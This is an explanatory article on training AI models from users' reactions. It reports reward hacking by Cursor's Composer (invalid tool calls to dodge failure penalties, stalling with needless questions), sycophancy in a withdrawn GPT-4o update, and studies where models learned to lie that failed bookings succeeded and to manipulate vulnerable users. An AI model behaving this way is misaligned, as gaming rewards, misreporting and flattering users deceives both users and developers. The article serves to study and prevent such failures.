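As one of Kongsilp's customer-service models learned from customers' thanks, its success rate in daily practice fell from 17% to under 1%, while its conversations grew from about 15 agent turns to 22. A developer who measured engagement by conversation length would have recorded an improvement.

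Independent evidence that the model has improved has to come from a measure that the developer didn't train on and that the model can't easily raise without doing the task, such as whether a database entry is correct. Measures closely related to the training signal don't qualify. If the model was trained on praise, for example, an increase in thumbs-up ratings may only reflect the same effect.

### Meta's live tests

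*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built these characters for entertainment and social conversation, so the stated goal was engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies.

The team also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, which had performed most consistently. Even these served only as extra scores for choosing which generated replies to use in fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues decided against using them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

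- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery and pleasantries are common.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had very different rates of positive reactions, so the predictor could score the kind of conversation instead of the reply.
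- The predictors relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

The first bias would be especially harmful in an assistant, because a model trained to get a thumbs-up would learn to skip clarifying questions. Asking "Do you mean the budget or the expenses sheet?" would have saved Priya two messages.

After the public launch in July 2024, the team compared each new version with the one in use for seven days, typically giving each to 10% of traffic. They measured breadth, roughly the average share of days on which a user engaged, and depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. For each measure,

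lift = 100 × (average with new model / average with old model − 1)

Depth can mislead on its own. Suppose 500 people send an average of 20 messages each with the old model, and the new model drives away 200 who had sent only 5 each. The other 300 still send 9,000 messages, or 30 each. Depth rises by 50%, although the model loses 40% of its users and a tenth of its messages. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because the new model affects who stays to be counted.

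The table gives the lifts for the eight versions after launch, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows how often Meta's reward model rated the new version's replies above the previous version's on user prompts.

| Version | Breadth lift, % | Depth lift, % | Reward model's preference, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2 |
| 9 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6 |
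| 10 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7 |
| 11 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5 |
| 12 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7 |
| 13 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8 |
| 14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1 |
| 15 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7 |

Nie and colleagues say seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures show a small drop in breadth for version 8. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) clearly improved both.

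Version 12 is the best argument for live testing. On prompts from user traffic, it had the highest reward-model win rate of any version, yet users engaged less deeply with it. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%, which suggests that training had exploited quirks in how the reward model scored user traffic. The team decided to keep the win rate below 65% in future. That limit looks doubtful, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and did very well. A gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts is a more promising warning sign, although the evidence for it comes from a single failure.

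We can't tell from the lifts how much the user signals contributed, because the team published no live test with and without them. Other features changed too, such as image generation, which was introduced in version 9 and raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test, about as much as the version's whole gain. One comparison isolates the value of fresh logs. Training the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's conversations gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training it on prompts from older versions.

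Measures other than engagement moved in different directions. The headline improvement in instruction following, from 59.2% to 84.8% on IFEval, came before launch, so live traffic can't explain it. Between versions 8 and 14, IFEval rose from 81.1% to 86.7% and a maths score from 55.4% to 58.7%, while a basic programming score (MBPP) fell from 70.0% to 55.8%. The rate of false refusals, where the model turns down a harmless request, fell by more than half on user traffic. Nie and colleagues say that models had to pass automated safety checks and adversarial testing before release, but they give no figures for requests the model should have refused, so the drop in false refusals could partly reflect a model that refuses fewer requests of every kind, including harmful ones.

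### A test plan

A developer needs at least three models for a fair test: the current one, one trained on users' reactions, and a control trained the same way on the same requests but without those reactions. If the control improves just as much, the reactions added nothing. The test conversations should come from users who aren't in the training data, and from a later period.

The next step is to check whether each model avoids specific problems unprompted. For each complaint in the test set, a reviewer writes down the problem as a yes-or-no question before seeing any new answers. Each model then gets the original request without the complaint. For Priya's request, one question would be whether the total comes from the expenses sheet. Another would be whether the total includes the second tab, which the reviewer would know to ask only after opening the file. Reviewers should verify factual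 corrections first and leave out personal preferences. The set also needs requests that drew no complaint, because a model can fix old problems while creating new ones.

Researchers can use an AI judge to answer these questions at scale if its answers agree with people's on a sample of real cases, but a kappa of 0.24 is too low to justify this.

People should also compare whole answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. Each pair needs more than one reviewer, because single reviewers' labels can hide an improvement. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model on such labels, its accuracy was about 59% before training and 60% after. On pairs where three reviewers agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Those pairs were probably easier, so the developer should report the disagreements as well. If people prefer the new model 55% of the time, it takes about 780 pairs to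 have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. For long answers, it helps to give reviewers specific claims to check, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators found whole answers too hard to compare.

Where possible, the developer should also measure outcomes that the user's opinion can't influence, such as whether the code passes hidden tests, the booking exists or the finance department accepts the claim. The developer should report these results separately for each type of task, because a gain on common tasks can hide a large drop on rare ones.

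Safety tests should pair requests the model ought to refuse with similar-looking harmless ones, and score the two kinds separately. WildReward's correction for unfair complaints greatly improved one score but worsened the other. The tests should also include questions the model can't answer, because users tend to prefer a confident guess to "I don't know".

The developer should release the new model only if it passes these tests, and at first only to a small, randomly chosen group of users. Each user should keep the same version, since the model's early replies affect how people write later messages. Before starting, the developer should choose one main outcome, the length of the test and the levels of harm that would end it early. Reviewers should check a random sample of replies from both the old and new models, including replies that users didn't respond to. If thanks and return visits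 go up but the share of correct answers doesn't, the developer should keep the old model and find out what people like about the new one's replies.

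## How models earn better reactions without doing better work

Training on corrections can reduce the number of corrections without reducing the number of errors. An error leads to a correction only if the user notices it and decides to object. Leaving aside corrections that are themselves wrong,

corrections per reply = share of replies with an error × P(user notices | error) × P(user objects | notices)

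Suppose 200 of an assistant's 1,000 replies contain an error, users notice half of these, and they object to 60% of the ones they notice. The developer sees 60 corrections. If training makes the errors harder to spot, so that users notice only a quarter of them, the developer sees 30 corrections, although 200 replies still contain an error.

A real improvement can also look like a setback. Suppose a new version names the source file for every figure. It makes only 150 errors, but users now notice 80% of them, so corrections rise from 60 to 72. This version would have served Priya better, but penalising corrections would train the assistant to stop naming its files.

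Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so this can happen without any plan to deceive.

### Cursor's five-hour training loop

The code editor Cursor has its own model, Composer, which edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains it on users' reactions. Developers usually train coding models in simulated programming environments. These can imitate a computer very closely but a programmer much less convincingly, so Cursor decided to learn from real programmers.

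Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version of Composer. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, and tests the new version to check that it hasn't got worse. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users. Because the cycle takes about five hours, the training data comes from the same version that Cursor is updating, or one very close to it. With older data, training is more likely to keep reinforcing a behaviour after it has stopped helping.

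In a live comparison by Cursor, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no baseline rates or margins of error, so it's hard to tell how much these changes matter. The first two measures are also close to what Cursor trained on, so they are weak evidence that the code improved.

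### Two exploits

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

Nothing in this scheme rewarded a broken call. Broken calls may have become more common only because training made failed edits less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions have to add up to 1, so when failed edits became less likely, actions that training neither rewarded nor penalized could become more likely.

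The discarded examples would also have made the results look better. Suppose a model succeeds on 30 of 100 hard tasks. If it breaks the tool call on 50 of the 70 it would have failed, the developer sees 30 successes in 50 attempts, and the success rate appears to double from 30% to 60%. Users still get 30 working edits. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures. Other developers can check for the same problem by comparing the number of user requests with the number of scored attempts.

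In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This was harder to spot because it looked polite. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. It hasn't published either version of the reward formula.

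### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor argues that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack becomes in effect a "bug report". Cursor adds that if the reward measures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model.

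That last claim is true but doesn't help much, since both exploits arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. The bug-report argument is better, because a programmer who asks for an edit and gets a third clarifying question will certainly notice. But Cursor says its own monitoring caught the excess questions, and doesn't mention complaints. The argument also doesn't apply to failures users can't see.

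*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In 41% of the sessions, which the paper calls vibe coding, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed, or saved to the project's history. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves. A model developer who used the share of lines kept as a reward would conclude that the agent did better work when vibe coding.

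But an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in jointly written commits and 0.12 in commits that people wrote alone. Complaints didn't reflect this difference either, since users of Claude Code, the agent behind most of the data, pushed back after about 46% of prompts regardless of how the code was being written.

Baumann and colleagues caution that people may keep more vibe-coded lines because the code suits them better or because they check it less. The three groups may also have worked on different kinds of projects, and a scanner raises some false alarms. But users pushed back on nearly half of all prompts, and their objections still did not reveal a threefold difference in vulnerabilities.

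People do find other faults, but too late for a five-hour cycle. Cursor usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GitHub Copilot replaced a number in an Intel code library with a named constant that it never defined. This caused a runtime error, and the faulty line stayed in the library for over three weeks. At Cursor's fastest pace, about 100 new versions of a model could go out in that time, and the early ones might have learned from the line as an edit the user had kept.

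The same study tracked problems that AI tools had introduced into more than 6,000 public projects and found that 22.7% were still there in the latest version. About nine in ten of all the problems it found were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, so developers may have knowingly left many of them. The 22.7% figure is too broad to use as an error rate for kept code, but it does mean that keeping code isn't the same as approving of everything in it.

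Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain how Cursor measures quality when it tests changes to the software around its models. Cursor tracks what fraction of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals, and uses a language model to check users' replies for signs of satisfaction. Heule and Katz treat a pasted stack trace (the error report from a crashed program) as a reliable sign of failure, and a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success. The stack trace is reliable evidence, but moving on is weaker, since the user may not have run the first feature yet.

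### When asking a question pays

An invented reward shows how a model can learn to ask too many questions. A kept edit earns +1, a rejected edit earns −1, and a question earns 0. If p is the chance that the user keeps the edit, the average reward for editing is

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The expected reward for an edit is negative when p, its chance of success, is below 50%, so the model scores higher by asking a question instead, even if the user's answer can't help. If the model can't tell easy edits from hard ones, and users keep 45% of its edits overall, it scores highest by never editing anything.

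The developer can make each question cost 0.2. The model then gains by asking only when 2p − 1 is below −0.2, which moves the threshold to 40%. The model with a 45% success rate goes back to editing. In general, if a kept edit earns a, a rejected one loses b and a question costs c, the model should edit when

p > (b − c) / (a + b)

A fixed penalty for asking questions discourages useful questions as much as pointless ones. Suppose the model has a 45% chance of choosing the right file, and asking "Which file?" would raise this to 90%. If the average reward is −0.1 for editing straight away and −0.2 for asking first, the model guesses which file to edit.

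It helps to credit the question with the result of the edit that follows. Asking first then gets a reward of (2 × 0.9 − 1) − 0.2, or 0.6, far better than guessing. A pointless question that leaves the chance of success at 45% gets −0.3. Under this rule, asking increases the reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. But the developer has to wait for the whole task to finish, and some users will leave before it does.

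Holding back can also be the right behaviour, and Cursor had earlier trained Tab, its autocomplete model, to do so deliberately. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. By the formula above, the model should show a suggestion only if the chance that the user will accept it is at least 25%.

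The real reward was more complicated but had a similar effect. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If Tab had as many chances to make suggestions as before, users accepted about the same number (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They benefited from seeing fewer bad suggestions, which interrupt typing, but the 28% figure alone would make the new model look much more useful than it was.

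Reflection, an AI company, used nearly the same arithmetic to train its open-weight model Beam to admit ignorance. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a correct answer to a factual question earned 1, declining to answer earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0, so answering again scored better on average only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Confident errors became rarer, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same. This worked better than Cursor's accidental version because "I don't know" is a useful reply from a model that doesn't know, and because Reflection scored answers against verified ones instead of relying on users' reactions.

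Reflection's earlier reward had five levels and scored confident correct answers higher than hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from how a reply sounded, so the model learned to exploit the reward through its wording. Reflection then switched to three levels and instructed the judge to treat hedged answers as declining to answer.

### Follow-up questions that spread

Beam also learned to ask unnecessary questions from tasks where asking was correct. Reflection trained it with simulated users in settings such as customer service. Some of these users left out necessary information at the start, so the model had to ask for it. After this training, Beam asked follow-up and clarifying questions in ordinary conversations, where it already had the information it needed.

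Reflection responded by adding two graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalised unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions after a complete answer and the model's praise for its own answer. The other penalised withheld content, such as when the model asked for clarification though it could have answered, or refused without good reason.

The size of each penalty depended on how often human reviewers agreed with the grader's flag. Otherwise, a grader that often mistakes useful questions for needless ones would teach the model to guess. Reflection then multiplied the reward by the graders' factors. In a hypothetical case, a reward of 0.8 multiplied by a factor of 0.7 becomes 0.56.

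The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the penalties reduced both follow-up questions and clarifications, but it doesn't say by how much or how many of the lost questions were useful. The number of useful questions lost matters to anyone copying the method. In the SWE-chat data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users pushed back on almost half, and many of those users might have welcomed another question.

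### Provocations and goodbyes

The same problem appeared in social chatbots before it appeared in coding agents. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used logs from BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, containing 3.1 million bot messages and as many user messages from August 2022 to January 2023. For each signal, such as whether the user wrote back, they trained a classifier to predict it from the conversation and the bot's message. They then had BlenderBot generate 20 possible replies and chose the one the classifier scored highest.

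Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original bot's on how sensible, engaging and friendly they were. The second column below gives the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. A language model labelled the behaviours in the other columns and matched the researchers' labels over 90% of the time.

| Signal used to choose replies | Lead over the original bot, points | Controversial, % | Unfriendly, % | Seeking information, % |
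|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0 | 9.0 | 32.5 |
| User writes back | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| User writes at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 56.0 |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 60.0 |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 41.0 |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 49.0 |

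Choosing replies that kept people talking didn't improve crowdworkers' ratings of the bot, and it produced the most controversial replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that some of these provoked users into answering. Aiming for long answers from users gave the highest ratings, but unfriendly replies rose from 18 to 25 in a sample of 200, a difference that could be chance. Aiming for joyful answers raised the ratings nearly as much and halved the controversial replies.

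Joy isn't a safe target either, because a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects that users want to discuss. In the last column, picking the most probable of the 20 replies, with no signal from users, already raised information-seeking to 43.0%, so the signals explain only part of the increase.

BlenderBot's underlying model stayed the same throughout. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* and trained Meta's assistant to win heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They first built a reward model to predict how likely a message was to get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in hearts that Meta saw in live tests.

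The researchers then trained three versions with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but weighted hearts at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. In a live test, the 0.1 version got 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version got 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%.

The third version also said "bye" more often. Users often gave a heart as they were leaving, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said it on every turn. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This was too few, whereas Cursor's reward had pushed its model to ask too many.

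The model trained most strongly for hearts received about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, but roughly 2,000 more of those replies contained "bye". The reward model had correctly predicted that hearts would rise, so checking its predictions against live hearts could not have exposed the problem. Han and colleagues limited the damage by lowering the weight on hearts. They also propose, but didn't test, rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness. This would allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage it in answer to "hello".

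### Exploits to expect from each signal

Replacing one measure with another often just changes how a model inflates its score. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub first optimised its Copilot autocomplete for the share of suggestions that programmers accepted, and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple ones. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then made suggestions too long by filling them with comments. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments and now tracks the acceptance rate, how many suggested characters remain in the final code, and other measures.

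Developers have seen models delay risky edits, say needless goodbyes and provoke users. The rephrasing and abandonment rows below are mostly predictions based on the incentives. Each row applies when the developer rewards or penalises the signal as stated. If a developer counted users leaving as a success, the easiest exploit would be to give a confident answer that looks complete, like Priya's €2,815.

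| Signal | Cheapest way to game it | How this shows in the logs | Counter-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing, penalised | Ask a question before every attempt, or cover every possible meaning in one long reply | Rephrasing falls, but replies get longer or the assistant attempts fewer requests | Score the finished task, with a small cost for questions and extra length |
| Correction, penalised | Give vague answers that users can't check, or agree with users who are mistaken | Replies contain fewer figures and sources; corrections fall, but reviewers find as many errors as before | Review a random sample of replies, including those that drew no reaction |
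| Thanks, rewarded | Use warmer language and end the conversation early | Thanks and farewells rise together, while task success stays flat or falls | Count thanks only if the reply also passes a separate check of the result |
| Continuation, rewarded | End with a needless question or a provocative remark | Conversations get longer, but users finish no more tasks | Penalise needless questions and hostile replies, using graders tested against human labels |
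| Abandonment, penalised | Hold back part of the answer so that the user has to ask for it | Users send more messages per finished task, often asking for something the first reply should have included | Reward complete first replies, and leave departures unscored unless other evidence shows what happened |
| Kept edit, rewarded | Make only small, safe edits and avoid the rest | The share of kept edits rises while edits per request fall or invalid tool calls increase | Score every request, run tests and security scans on kept code, and check it again weeks later |

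## Sycophancy and the targeting of susceptible users

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. A developer can train a model to do this by penalising replies that users correct, even without rewarding flattery. People who believe something false will often object to a true reply, and the easiest way for an assistant to avoid the objection is to agree with them.

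In a hypothetical example, 10% of an assistant's users hold a false belief about the subject they raise. If the assistant answers accurately, 60% of these users try to correct it. If it agrees with them, 5% do, perhaps because they have since looked up the answer. Accurate replies to these users therefore lead to corrections in 6% of all conversations, and agreeable replies in 0.5%. A developer who counts corrections would see a large improvement if the assistant switched to agreeing, although 10% of its replies would then be wrong.

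The other users may not notice any change, because agreement and accuracy conflict only when the user is mistaken. For the same reason, a test made up of questions like "When did the Titanic sink?" can miss the problem. The test should also include questions that contain a mistake, such as "The Titanic sank in 1911, didn't it?"

### How quickly agreement spreads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic. They analysed training that pushes a model towards higher rewards while keeping it close to its starting behaviour. If every agreeing reply earns the same reward and every accurate reply earns another, their result simplifies to

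odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(λ × (reward for agreeing − reward for accuracy))

Here λ is how strongly training favors higher-reward replies. If each correction subtracts 1 point, mistaken users give agreeing replies an average reward of −0.05 and accurate replies −0.60, a gap of 0.55. A model that agreed with 20% of mistaken users before training would agree with 43% of them at λ = 2 and 80% at λ = 5. One that started at 1% would reach only 3% and 14%. A model is therefore partly protected on subjects where it reliably gives accurate answers, and the damage should be worst where its answers are already inconsistent.

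Comparing average rewards isn't always enough to predict sycophancy, because rewards vary from reply to reply. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make a strongly optimised model more sycophantic, even if agreeing replies score lower on average. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing replies higher than others, and the direction of the gap predicted how the trained model's behaviour changed. They studied rewards learned from people's comparisons of replies, but their formula works for any reward, including one based on corrections.

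### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

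The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In a shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

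OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to show whether the testers were right, because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had been trained partly on ratings.

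OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when the A/B results look good.

### What carries over from ratings to reactions

The GPT-4o update used thumbs-up ratings, which are explicit feedback, but part of the lesson also applies to implicit feedback. In both cases, the person judging the reply is the person it flatters, and they judge it before they have had time to act on it. Someone who enjoys hearing that they were right in an argument can type "thank you, exactly!" as easily as they can press a button. Liu and colleagues found that users also praise models for complying with improper requests.

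Other parts carry over less well. The few people who rate replies may not react like everyone else. Some implicit signals also have little to do with approval. A programmer who pastes in an error message is reporting what happened when the code ran, which the assistant can't change with compliments.

Corrections may be riskier than ratings as reward signals in one respect. A user who dislikes being contradicted can still give a thumbs-up to a thorough reply, but a correction like "No, it was 1911" rejects the very claim the user most needed to hear.

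### Learning whom to mislead

A model that flattered everyone would annoy the users who want honest advice, so it could get more reward by flattering only the users who rate flattery highly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce this strategy. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on these good-or-bad ratings with KTO, then used the updated model for the next round.

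They built four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Supporting the user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
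| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user going ahead, because the simulated user then had a good experience | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking results are the easiest to believe, because they don't depend on an unusual user. No user in that setting could see the tool fail, so any of them might have thanked the assistant for a false confirmation.

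Many real people would prefer honest advice in therapy-like conversations, so Williams and colleagues reran that setting with two kinds of user. Most rewarded good advice. The rest were "gameable", so a harmful reply could win their approval, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly. It did the same when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so it could use other differences to tell the two groups apart.

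A simple calculation shows why 2% of users can be enough. Suppose a reply earns +1 if the user likes it and −1 if not, gameable users like only flattery, and everyone else likes only honesty. Honesty with everyone earns an average of 0.96, and flattering everyone earns −0.96. If the model can tell the groups apart, it can flatter only the 2% and earn the maximum, 1, without losing any reward from the other 98%. A developer watching the average would see a small rise of 0.04 over honesty with everyone and probably see that as an improvement.

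Personalisation can make it easier to tell susceptible users from others. OpenAI said that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

### Why the safeguards only partly worked

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations. But the examples improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made a harmful model look safer.

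Those tests were poor at detecting the problem because general test questions don't include the user details that trigger the harmful behaviour. Models trained with only gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by casting doubt on a trip to New York because of the weather. This is harder to recognise as manipulation because a helpful assistant might also mention the weather.

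All the users in these experiments were simulated. The researchers instructed some of them to reward harm, so the results show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the finding wasn't limited to one model. Those models are small and old by today's standards, and a stronger filter might catch more.

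Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, found similar targeting in newer models, but with a different cause. They gave 15 models a hidden business goal in their instructions, without training them on feedback. In one example, an airline customer choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund mentioned that money was extremely tight. Without the goal, the model recommended the refund every time. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

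Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money problems to push the hidden goal. Jiang and colleagues compared each message with a matched one that said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across the nine open models, an openly stated goal increased this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their matched controls. The difference was 6.7 points for anxious customers. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot, so the models didn't target every weakness. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the goal at all.

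The study shows that many models can already turn a disclosed weakness into a sales argument, so feedback training wouldn't have to teach the skill from scratch, though the study doesn't show that training on reactions produces this behaviour. It also gives reason to doubt automatic filters, because AI judges without special training recognised exploitative replies with at most 62% accuracy on average, when guessing would have scored 50%. Detectors trained to spot them reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't seen in training.

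### Whether real people reward it

People seem to prefer replies that take their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a supportive or a critical version of GPT-4o.

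Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats, they were also 13% more willing to use the model again for similar questions. Yet they were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on their judgement were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't significantly reduce its influence on their judgement.

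The comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery. For their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the support, and a tactful reply that raised the other person's side might have scored higher. In the live chats, nobody established who had been right, so some participants may have had good reason to feel more confident. The ratings also came from a survey, and people might react differently when nobody asks for their opinion.

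*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million real conversations from December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might lead someone to a false belief, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The usual cause was the model agreeing too readily with what the user already believed.

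The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. When there were signs that users had acted against their own values or made moral judgements that weren't really theirs, the share was well below average, probably because these signs often included regret.

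Users weren't offered alternatives to the harmful replies, so these ratings can't show that they preferred them to better ones. But the accompanying comments point to a risk in training on implicit feedback. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who accepted ready-made personal messages with "perfect" or "I'll send this", and others who thanked Claude after it had confirmed a conspiracy theory. A labeller would record all of these as praise. Some people who sent such messages later wrote that they had "regretted it instantly", but a developer would know this only if they came back to say so.

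The same study tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to tempt it into disempowering answers. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. This is a better result than the users' ratings would suggest, but developers could not rely on such a model to remove the problem.

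People can also fail to notice manipulation that harms them. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

### The case for training on corrections anyway

When users can check the result, a reward signal based on their corrections penalizes flattery as well as mistakes. If an assistant praises a programmer's broken code, the programmer's next message will probably report an error. Users are also usually right about their own files and wishes, so deferring to a user who says she meant the other file is helpful rather than sycophantic.

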